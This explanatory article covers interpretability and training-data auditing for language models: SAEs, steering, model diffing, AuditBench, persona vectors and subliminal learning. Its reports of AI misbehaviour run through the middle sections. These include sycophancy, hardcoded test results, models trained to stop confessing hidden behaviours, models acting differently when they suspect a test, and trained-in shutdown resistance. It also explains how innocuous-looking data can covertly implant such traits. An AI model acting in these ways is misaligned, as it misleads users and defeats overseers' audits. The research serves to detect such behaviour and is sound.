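# Making What AI Models Learn in Training Readable to Human Overseers

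## What training changes in a model and why it is hard to read

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Instead of writing rules for its behaviour, developers train it with a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until its outputs come close enough to some target. This gives them a working model but no description of what its weights encode. The facts, skills, dispositions and internal mechanisms that training adds are the model's learned content. Researchers are trying to turn learned content into descriptions that people can read and check, and much of this work dates from 2025 and 2026.

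On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, before its staff understood what the latest round of training had taught it. The rollout finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains as giving answers that look better to a human judge but aren't. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists flattery, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among the symptoms. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, ChatGPT wrote affirmations praising hunger and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday and began moving users back to the previous version on Monday.

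The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user clicks sometimes favour agreeable answers. The automated evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model had liked it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but they had no measurement to support their concern because OpenAI's release process didn't include a sycophancy evaluation. The company released the update.

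### The stages of training

Companies say little about how they train their commercial models, so the clearest view of a whole training run comes from an open project. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) for models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model processes up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), predicting the next token at each position. The training program measures the error in these predictions and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The Olmo team then continued training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on long documents. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not yet reliably act as an assistant.

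Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, that dataset consists of example answers, written by people or other models, which the model learns to imitate. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked better. The common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, trains on the pairs directly, without the separate reward model that older methods needed. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics or code, the score can come from a fixed rule that checks whether the answer is right. For helpfulness or tone, it has to come from a less exact measure, such as a second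 model's judgement or users' clicks.

The 32-billion-weight Olmo model took about 47 days to pretrain, including the two follow-on stages, and about nine days to post-train. Post-training nevertheless determines much of what users notice. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) calls it the main stage at which developers shape behaviour, and criticises it for combining many different goals into a single score. The model can also learn anything that correlates with a high score, whether or not the developers wanted it.

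### Weights, activations and superposition

A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use. The model turns incoming text into lists of numbers and passes them through its layers, which multiply them by the weights. The intermediate results, called activations, differ for every input.

Neither weights nor activations come with labels. A single weight helps process almost every text, so its value means nothing in isolation, and subtracting the old weights from the new ones after fine-tuning only gives another list of billions of numbers. Activations look more promising because researchers can watch them change with the input. Early work tried to interpret individual neurons, each of which contributes one number to an activation. This proved difficult because single neurons respond to several unrelated things, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recounts.

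The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model can represent more concepts than it has numbers to store them in, provided that each concept occurs rarely. For example, an activation of two numbers can represent three concepts if their directions run from the centre of a clock face towards 3, 7 and 11. When only the 11-o'clock concept is present, with strength 2, the activation is (−1, 1.73). When only the 7-o'clock concept is present at that strength, it is (−1, −1.73). The first number is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it alone which of the two concepts is present. This works as long as the concepts seldom occur together. If all three are present equally, they cancel and the activation is (0, 0).

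A model may also learn something a person would not have guessed, a difficulty that better decoding would not remove. *Open Problems* mentions image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, and a small model that learned to do a form of addition using Fourier transforms, a strategy researchers understood only afterwards.

### Features, probes, steering and adapters

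Directions may be the right unit to study, rather than single numbers. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept; the further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the concept is present. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a feature in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, that is tied to refusing requests for copyrighted material. Some concepts are clearly directions of this sort, but researchers have found exceptions.

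A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for features without being told what to look for. It is a small two-layer network. The first layer turns an activation *a* into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, none of them negative and most of them zero. The second layer rebuilds the activation as â, by adding up the feature directions *d*, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training minimises

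‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

which is the single-layer case of the objective that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, use. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between them. On the clock face, strengths of (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 3) for the three concepts rebuild exactly the same activation, since equal amounts of all three cancel. The penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the solution with one active feature, which here is the true one. People or language models then name each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

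SAEs lose information. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power. The features an SAE finds also depend on the text used to train it. SAEs trained on chats had good features for refusing harmful requests, which SAEs trained on pretraining data generally lacked. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports both results. The second means that a tool built on the wrong data can miss what post-training added.

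A probe is a small classifier that detects one concept, chosen in advance, from a model's activations. To build a probe for flattery, a researcher would label a few thousand replies as flattering or not, record the model's activations on each, and train a classifier to predict the label from the activations. Probes take little compute, but they find only what someone decided to look for. They also show only correlation, so the model may not use the information a probe detects.

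Steering tests cause and effect more directly. Researchers add a direction to the model's activations, or subtract it, as the model runs and observe how the output changes. When Anthropic researchers suppressed the copyright feature, the model tried to write out song lyrics but did it badly. When they amplified it, the model refused on copyright grounds to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. In a Llama model, amplifying an "American exceptionalism" feature produced assertions of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. Amplification alone is therefore weak evidence that a feature drives a model's ordinary behavior.

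The last tool is the LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights trained to change a model's behaviour while the original weights stay frozen. The model uses *W* + *BA* in place of a weight matrix *W*, where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. A matrix with 8,192 rows and columns has about 67 million entries, while *B* and *A* with an inner width (the "rank") of 64 have about one million between them. Developers like adapters because training them takes fewer computing resources than training the full model. Adapters are also useful for studying what a model learned, because everything the fine-tuning added is in one small, separate set of weights.

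### Why tests are not enough

An alternative is to test the finished model thoroughly, which developers do, but people can write tests only for problems they have already thought of. This is Anthropic's main argument for looking inside models. The GPT-4o update fits it well, since OpenAI released the update without a test for sycophancy even though staff had discussed the risk. Later, from GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models put goblins and gremlins into more and more of their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) notes that the habit developed without the drop in test scores that reveals an ordinary bug. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* traces it to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the goblin mentions.

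Another weakness of tests, which grows as models improve, is that a model may behave differently when it recognises one. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that translates activations into sentences. On 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, those sentences showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The sentences can be wrong, so these figures are rough, but a gap that large is still a reason to doubt that good behaviour in tests carries over to ordinary use.

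### What a description has to do

A good description of what training changed has to be accurate, complete enough to include the changes that matter for the decision at hand, and specific enough to let a reader predict behaviour on new inputs. Before releasing the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI could have described its tone as warmer. That might well have been accurate, and some of the expert testers were thinking about tone. But the description would have left out the change that mattered, and nobody could have used it to predict how the model would answer someone with an impulsive plan.

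Prediction is the most useful of these requirements because it can be used to check the others. "This model recognises fish" and "this model recognises fingers around a fish" fit the same photographs, but only the second predicts failure on a fish lying on a table. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* criticises researchers for often treating a plausible explanation as an established one, and lists convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false. Completeness is harder to check, because a successful prediction does not show whether there are other changes that nobody has described.

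Researchers can look for evidence of what a model learns in several places. They can examine the training data before training starts, as Bhalla and colleagues do when they search it for the concepts that separate preferred answers from rejected ones. After training, they can compare the old and new models' weights, or their activations on the same text. These methods are called white-box because they use the models' internals. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, so outsiders can also compare the two models this way. Checkpoints saved during training can show when a behaviour appeared, though few developers publish them. A language model can also describe in words what it has learned, but the description may be false.

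### Reviewing a model by its changes

Most of these methods compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Software engineers routinely do the same with code. When an update changes fifty lines of a million-line program, they use a "diff" tool to display those fifty lines and review them instead of the whole program.

The same idea for neural networks goes back to Chris Olah and the Clarity team he led at OpenAI. Lindsey and colleagues, including Olah, date it to 2018. It reached a wider audience through Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which LessWrong's *Model Diffing* page credits for the phrase "model diffing". Hubinger stressed that the post was an interpretation and might not match what Olah believed. The post describes model diffing as systematically comparing models in terms of high-level concepts, and suggests doing this throughout training so that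 an overseer can follow how a model is changing. It also cautions that the case for checking models with interpretability tools is strongest when the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools.

Diffing is useful only if training changes a small part of the model, and there is some reason to think this is true of fine-tuning. Lindsey and colleagues cite findings that fine-tuned models largely reuse the mechanisms of their base models, and that SAEs built for a base model mostly still work on the fine-tuned one. Their crosscoder is an SAE trained on two or more models at once so that the models' features can be compared. Even so, Anthropic warns that one comparison can turn up thousands of features, of which only a few may correspond to real risks. A diff also does not reveal faults that the earlier version already had. Anthropic suggests that diffing might have flagged the change in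 GPT-4o before release, but this is conjecture, and Anthropic had not yet applied its method to frontier models when it published the suggestion.

### Model organisms and AuditBench

It is hard to check a description of what a model has learned when nobody knows the true answer. Researchers get around this with model organisms, which are models they train to have a known behaviour. The term comes from biology, where laboratories study a few species, such as fruit flies and mice, in depth and apply the lessons to others. The 2019 post describes a similar approach called an "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters an image classifier, for example to label any picture of a dog and a cat together as a rifle, and another has to find the alteration using only interpretability tools. Human players are expensive, and they cannot play again once they know the answer.

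In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human player with a language model and built 56 targets for it to examine. They started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and trained each target to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 concerning behaviours. Some of these show up in many conversations, such as flattering the user or trying to make the user emotionally attached. Others need a trigger. One model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers, one subtly favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and one fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results.

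The team implanted each behaviour in two ways, both with rank-64 LoRA adapters. In transcript distillation, the model trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trained on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Both kinds of model often confessed when asked, which would have made the game too easy. The team therefore collected prompts that drew out confessions, had another model rewrite the answers to remove the revealing parts, and trained the models again. In one version of this second training, the models only learned to imitate the cleaned-up answers. In the other, they also trained on the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and these models confessed less. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of training against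 confession give the 56 models.

The investigator agent is Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model that can chat with the target and, in most conditions, use one additional tool, such as an SAE or a steering vector. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must stop and submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A separate language model compares the guesses with the true answer, and one match counts as success. The team ran 16 investigations for every combination of target and tool, so that differences in the success rate reflect the tools more than luck.

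The agent gets a generous ten guesses and, unlike a real auditor, starts with the information that there is something to find. The targets may also be unusually easy to read. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning of this kind changes a small, interpretable part of a model, whereas behaviour that emerges from ordinary training could be spread much more widely. All their main results come from a single base model. The team did not remove that model's existing quirks, so an agent can score nothing for reporting one of them, even if it is a real problem.

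## Predicting from the training data what a model will learn

AuditBench starts with models that already have a hidden behaviour. Developers would rather discover such a behaviour before training, while they can still remove the examples that would cause it. Reading the training data works when a model learns only what the examples show, but training can also change behaviour outside the domain the data covers, which researchers call a side effect of training.

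### Why reading the data is not enough

The best-known side effect is emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on programming answers with security holes, and the models began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives other examples. Training on outdated bird names led a model to act as if it lived in the nineteenth century. A business-skills dataset that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.7 turned out, after deployment, to have made the model more dishonest. In a summer 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Owain Evans discussed a model trained on harmless facts about one person, such as a favourite soup or composer. The facts fitted Adolf Hitler, and after training the model began to identify as him.

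A careful reader could find the security holes in the code, but few would guess that training on that code would change how the model talks about other subjects. No single example in the Hitler data has anything wrong with it, and the dataset would have passed a thorough safety audit.

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that a model picks up a character from its training examples and then shows it in everything it writes. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained models on answers to questions about health, careers and car maintenance that were either merely wrong or written by a model playing an evil character. Training on the evil answers produced far more malice on unrelated questions, with almost no loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Training on the wrong answers produced almost none, although MMLU scores fell.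 Su and colleagues counted only clear intent to harm or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts as malice, so a model could regularly give dangerous advice and still score near zero.

With a wider definition, bad advice does spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe answers about medicine or extreme sports and measured how often they then gave unsafe answers about cooking, home repairs and other subjects. The rates in the trained domain and in another domain follow a simple rule:

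Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained domain)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which stretches out rates near 0% and 100%. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe repair advice 31% of the time. If its rate for medical advice were 84%, its rate for repair advice would be 54%. For each pair of domains, a single line roughly fitted all five models across different learning rates and training lengths. When the researchers predicted the rates of a model left out of the fit, the median R² (the share of variation the predictions explain) was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophancy.

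This forecast is useful to a developer who already knows a model has learned something bad and wants to know how far it has spread. But it requires the rate in the trained domain, which nobody can measure until after training.

### Searching preference data for concepts

Real datasets are also too big to read. Dolci, the preference dataset behind the Olmo 3 models, has 259,842 usable pairs of answers. Someone reading one pair a minute, eight hours a day, would need more than two years of working days to finish. They could still easily miss small differences between preferred and rejected answers that recur across thousands of pairs, and preference training responds to those differences.

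In June 2026, Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, published a way to search a preference dataset before training on it. Their method uses the model's own activations to compare the preferred answers with the rejected ones. If a concept is more active in the preferred answers, preference training will probably strengthen it.

They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's example answers to get the model as it stands just before preference training. They then trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on its activations, with around 128 features active at a time. An SAE often splits one concept into many narrow features, so they grouped features that tend to be active on the same texts and kept 814 groups.

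Next they ran both answers of every pair through the model. A feature counts as present in an answer if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens. For each pair of answers and each group of *n* features, the team computed

u = (features present only in the preferred answer − features present only in the rejected answer) / *n*

If four of a group's ten features are present only in the preferred answer and one only in the rejected answer, u is 0.3. A positive u means the concept is more present in the preferred answer.

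A plain average of u over the dataset could mislead, because longer answers activate more features of every kind, and preferred answers may simply be longer. The team therefore sorted the pairs by subject and compared each subject with the rest of the data:

Δ = average u within the subject − average u outside it

The researchers sorted by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer was preferred, so that the sorting itself could not create the difference. They also split the data in half and dropped any result whose sign differed between the halves. GPT-5-mini wrote a description of each remaining group from examples, and the researchers browsed the examples to check it.

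A companion search groups prompts that activate similar features, then looks for concepts that shift from rejected to preferred answers on those prompts in particular. If refusals are more common among preferred answers overall, for example, the dataset might reward appropriate refusals of dangerous requests or unwanted refusals of harmless ones, and only a search that takes the prompt into account can distinguish the two.

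To test the predictions, the team trained the model on Dolci with DPO. They ran the SAE on the answers the model gave to Dolci prompts before and after DPO, and compared the change in each group of features with the predicted change. R² was 0.9 for the search that begins with answers and 0.58 for the search that begins with prompts. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the lower figure to rarity, since a group of prompts often makes up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs.

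An R² of 0.9 is a good fit, but it doesn't mean the method finds 90% of what a model learns. The test prompts came from the training data, so the figure is weak evidence about side effects in unrelated conversations. The same SAE produced both the prediction and the measurement, so both miss any concept it lacks. Some agreement is also expected, because DPO is meant to make the model's answers more like the preferred ones. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which is written for general readers and also promotes the company's product, reports only the 0.9, although the strangest discoveries came from the search that scored 0.58.

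### What the search found in Dolci

Some of Dolci's preferred answers comply with harmful requests that the rejected answers refuse. Many of these requests use a fictional setting as an excuse. In one, the user asks the model to play a rogue AI in Cyberia, a world where real-world ethics don't apply, and to find a dealer for an unnamed substance. The preferred answer complies. After DPO, the model also tried to help a supposed thriller writer describe illegally converting a handgun to automatic fire, which it had refused to do before.

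Refusals of harmful requests also fell in Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion weights, and in a 70-billion-weight Llama model that the team trained on another preference dataset, Tulu 3. Part of this was a general drop in refusals, since the models also refused fewer harmless requests after DPO than before it. The prediction was still right about an important change, which standard safety benchmarks confirmed.

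The search that starts from prompts found narrower problems. When prompts ask for resources on sensitive topics, the preferred answers contain more links. The trained model also produced more links, but the researchers checked them and found that almost all were invented, so its answers looked helpful but were worse than if they had included no links.

Sycophancy hardly changed on general benchmarks after DPO, which surprised the team. It did increase for one kind of prompt, pseudo-profound or nonsensical physics, where the model began praising the user instead of answering neutrally. The model also became better at recognising which benchmark a question came from, which makes later benchmark scores harder to trust.

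The oddest group consists of requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The preferred answers write the scene in vivid detail, while the rejected answers politely decline. After DPO, the model readily wrote such stories when asked. Ai2 (2026), the institute that made Dolci, contrasts this with the drop in refusals, because developers know to test for harmful compliance but nobody would have written a test for this behavior. The preference pairs were probably only part of the cause. The team later found a larger group of similar stories in Olmo's supervised fine-tuning data, and DPO still strengthened the behavior somewhat after they had filtered out the matching pairs.

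All these cases come from data whose true effects nobody knew in advance, so the team also planted a behaviour, alluding to OpenAI's goblins. They rewrote answers to 5% of the supervised prompts, and added new preference pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts, so that the favoured answers mentioned goblins. The trained model brought up goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions. Goodfire reports that its pipeline could find and remove this behaviour. The experiment Bhalla and colleagues describe is mainly evidence for removal, because they located the goblin concept using separate examples written to display it, which an auditor who had never heard of the goblins would not have had.

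### Persona vectors

A developer can check a dataset for a few traits that would be especially bad in a model, instead of searching it for every concept. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up.

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) extracts the persona vector for a trait using five pairs of instructions. In each pair, one instruction elicits the trait and the other suppresses it. The model answers questions under both. At one chosen layer, the researchers average the activations over the words of each answer and then over the answers. For each pair, they subtract the "suppressing" average from the "eliciting" one. The persona vector *v* is the mean of the five differences.

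To predict what a dataset will do, Chen and colleagues compare its answers with those that the untrained model would have given anyway. For each prompt *x* with training answer *y*, the model writes its own answer *y′*. The researchers record the average activation *a* on both and measure how much further the training answer extends along the persona vector:

ΔP = average over the dataset of [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y′*)] · *v* / ‖*v*‖

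A large positive ΔP for sycophancy means the dataset's answers are more sycophantic than the model's own, so training on them should make the model more sycophantic. Chen and colleagues found that datasets with a larger ΔP tended to produce a larger shift in the trait. Subtracting the score of the model's own answers matters because a dataset full of polite customer-service replies might score high on sycophancy without differing from what the model already does.

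In a related result, Su and colleagues report that the further fine-tuning had moved a model along an "evil" direction, the more strongly the model expressed that trait. They measured this movement from the fine-tuned model's activations, so the result supports the idea that the direction matters but does not test whether the trait can be predicted before fine-tuning. The directions do seem stable enough to use for such predictions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the directions for the traits evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous form early in pretraining and can still steer the model after post-training.

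Chen and colleagues also used the vectors during training, a method they call preventative steering. They add the persona vector to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Adding the vector makes the trait stronger, but the reasoning is that if the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning doesn't have to change the weights as much to produce it.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested preventative steering on three models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned the models on data that displayed sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. At the highest steering strength they tried, 3, sycophancy fell to 28–76%, depending on the model, but hallucination stayed at 70% or more on all three. MMLU scores barely changed. *Inoculation Adapters* got its best results at a strength of 5, so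 these tests may not show the full effect.

On Qwen2.5-7B, steering with the hallucination vector also cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72% to 4%, while hallucination fell only to 77%. The fine-tuning data had probably weakened the model's refusals, and the steering counteracted this. Each result comes from a single training run, but a direction labelled "hallucination" may also carry information about refusals. A dataset could then score high on it for reasons that have little to do with making things up.

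### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Persona vectors and concept searches probably work best when the training answers display the trait in some form. But in 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that does not appear to mention it, an effect they named subliminal learning.

Researchers start with two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, acquires a preference, such as a liking for owls. The teacher then writes lists of numbers, and the researchers filter out anything that might hint at owls. They fine-tune the other copy, the student, on the lists, and the student comes to prefer owls too. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), people cannot see the patterns in the numbers, so researchers have to use the model itself to locate them. Even an auditor who traced the preference to the right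 lists could not explain how they relate to owls.

Nobody has settled how this works. One proposal is that a model's output layer has too few dimensions to represent every word independently, so making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers slightly more likely. In later experiments, the effect also occurred without this overlap.

It is also unclear how much developers should worry. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the transfer is strongest at intermediate sizes of LoRA adapter and disappears when researchers fine-tune all the weights. It can also vanish when the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) differs between training and testing. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes the effect as apparently brittle. But *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to reinforcement learning, in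 a setup where the student trains only on its own answers and a judge model with a hidden trait scores each one. In some settings, the trait can reach the student through the scores alone, so someone inspecting the training run would find only the student's ordinary answers and their scores.

### 6,575 datasets with surprising side effects

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, because people had to construct each one by hand or find it by accident. That is too few to test a prediction method properly. In November 2026, Ye and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, published an automated way to make such datasets.

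They chose eight behaviours: recommending self-harm, encouraging drunk driving, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, acting like a person from the nineteenth century, reacting emotionally to criticism, pushing academic careers, and siding with a superior alien civilisation against humanity. For each behaviour, they looked for sets of about 150 prompts and answers that would produce it in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, while looking like ordinary training data. Two of their four methods come from research on subliminal learning.

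| Method | How it produces a dataset | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data evolution | A language model repeatedly edits short descriptions of datasets, and the best-scoring descriptions survive | 2,967 | 2,235 |
| Dataset policy gradient | Reinforcement learning trains a small model to rewrite ordinary answers so that training on them favours the behaviour | 2,048 | 882 |
| Phantom transfer | A teacher model with the trait answers ordinary questions, and filters remove answers that reveal the trait | 4,096 | 3,454 |
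| Logit-linear selection | A program picks existing examples whose answers become more likely when a system prompt gives a model the trait | 8 | 4 |

Data evolution rewards training data for producing the behaviour and for looking harmless. For each description, a language model writes full datasets, and the team fine-tunes Qwen on each dataset and measures the behaviour. Other language models judge whether the data looks natural and whether its effect would be hard to foresee. The search ran for 40 generations, with most of the weight on looking harmless.

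Searching against automated judges risks finding data that merely fools them. The team therefore used Gemma 4 31B as the judge during the search, and Claude Opus 4.8 and three versions of GPT-5.6 for the final assessment. They kept a dataset only if it raised the behaviour's rate above the 95% confidence interval for the untrained model's rate and at least three test answers showed the behaviour. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 remained.

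The final selection set no minimum for naturalness or surprise, so many datasets in the collection have side effects that are fairly easy to predict. But all three versions of GPT-5.6 failed to pick the target behaviour for 20% of the datasets. One of these contains sensible answers to everyday questions, such as how to thicken a stew, how to fix a printer and who designed the Hagia Sophia. After the model was trained on it, 5 of its 80 answers at least hinted at self-harm, and some plainly encouraged it.

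The team then asked machine-learning researchers to predict the side effects of 64 datasets. Twenty-five took part, and the team excluded four who missed an obvious test case. The remaining 21 each made eight predictions, choosing from the eight behaviours. They first saw ten examples from a dataset but could open all 150, and they typically spent 2.6 minutes on each dataset. In 63% of cases they named a behaviour that the dataset induces, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, was right in 86% of cases.

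Chance is as high as 50% because most of the datasets induce several behaviours, which the team discovered after the study and decided to count as correct. This makes the percentages hard to interpret. Two thirds of the 64 datasets make a model trained on them resist shutdown, so always giving that answer would have scored 67%, more than the researchers did. GPT-5.6 Sol gave it often, and it accounted for most of the model's correct answers other than the target behaviour. If only the target counts, the researchers were right 21% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, against 12.5% by chance. This stricter count measures skill better, and it shows GPT-5.6 Sol's lead just as clearly. The researchers might have done better with more time, although few real auditors could spend even 2.6 minutes on every 150 examples of a large dataset. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones,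 so scale alone may not eliminate the remaining errors.

Many of the side effects are weak, and some are unreliable. In a follow-up release with 18 behaviours, the team trained again on a sample of 540 datasets. Only 66% reproduced their target behaviour under a stricter rule that also compares the result with training on ordinary data. The team added this comparison because training on ordinary data could pass the original threshold for some behaviours. A few of the 6,575 "surprising" effects may therefore result from almost any fine-tuning of a small model. The team also trained every model with LoRA adapters, so the results don't show whether the datasets made by subliminal methods would work as well with full fine-tuning.

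### Whether a model's internals would help

GPT-5.6 Sol made its predictions by reading the training data, as the human researchers did. Ye and colleagues did not test any method that uses the internals of the model about to be trained. They name three candidates: persona vectors, the search by Bhalla and colleagues, and a technique from *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). As of early December 2026, no published work appears to have tested any of these on the Transluce datasets.

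The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who tried to predict the effects of subliminal data. They ran the untrained model over a dataset and averaged its last-token activations across the examples. Then they added this average, multiplied by a strength α, to the model's activations while it answered test questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" They used this altered model to approximate the trained one. On Qwen3-14B, this took about 450 seconds of computing, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for training.

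They used four datasets that had passed both keyword filters and screening by people and language models. Searching for keywords and asking GPT-4o both failed to detect anything. The activations gave mixed results:

| Preference | Before training | Predicted by Wang and colleagues | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
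| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are close. The forecast for Reagan gets the direction right but the size far wrong, and the one for New York is wrong altogether. Even the good results probably look better than they should. Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result as their prediction, but a developer couldn't choose α this way without already knowing the answer. The datasets also consisted entirely of biased examples, and the researchers expect mixtures with ordinary data to be harder. The experiment does show that activations can contain some information about a side effect even when a reader would find no sign of it in the text.

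In subliminal learning, the student starts as a copy of the teacher, so the effect of the numbers depends on the model as well as the data, and someone who reads only the data lacks information they need to predict it. The effects of the Transluce datasets seem to depend less on the model. Ye and colleagues trained five other models on them, from the Llama and Qwen families, and 72% of the datasets produced the side effect in all five, compared with 53% of those whose target none of the GPT-5.6 auditors had identified. Examining a model's internals may therefore help most with datasets whose effects are hardest to identify by reading them.

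Each candidate method has a weakness. The search by Bhalla and colleagues compares preferred with rejected answers, and the Transluce datasets have only one answer per prompt. The team has built a variant for such data, but the original method's R² of 0.9 does not carry over to it. An SAE might show that a dataset contains text about cooking and printers but give no hint of self-harm. Persona vectors require someone to name the trait in advance, which is a serious limitation for a developer worried about things like the fish.

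That limitation would not apply to the eight-way test that the human researchers took. Someone could extract a persona vector for each of the eight behaviours from Qwen3-1.7B, compute the eight ΔP scores for every dataset, put them on a common scale and pick the behaviour with the highest score. The result to beat is GPT-5.6 Sol's 57%. A perfect score may be impossible for any method, because some of the datasets do not consistently produce the same side effect.

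## Comparing internal activations before and after training

Forecasts based on the training data can miss things, so developers also need to inspect the trained model. If they have kept the earlier version, they can run the same text through both models and compare the activations. This gives a few thousand unlabeled differences for every token. Researchers make these readable either by breaking the activations into features that apply to both models or by averaging the differences to find a common direction.

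### How a crosscoder works

Two separately trained SAEs produce two unrelated lists of features, which are hard to compare. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, produces one list for both models. It takes the old and new models' activations on the same token, *a*ᴬ and *a*ᴮ, and computes a single set of feature strengths *f*. Each feature has two directions, *d*ᴬ for rebuilding the old model's activation and *d*ᴮ for rebuilding the new one's. Training minimises

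‖aᴬ − âᴬ‖² + ‖aᴮ − âᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

This is the SAE objective with a reconstruction term for each model and a penalty on both directions. If only the new model represents a concept, *d*ᴬ has nothing to rebuild and the penalty shrinks it to zero. The relative size of the two directions should therefore show whether a feature is shared or new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, express it as a score:

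Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖dᴮ‖ − ‖dᴬ‖) / max(‖dᴬ‖, ‖dᴮ‖))

A feature that only the new model uses scores 1, one that only the old model uses scores 0, and one that both use equally scores 0.5. Features that score from 0.4 to 0.6 count as shared, and those that score 0.9 or higher count as new.

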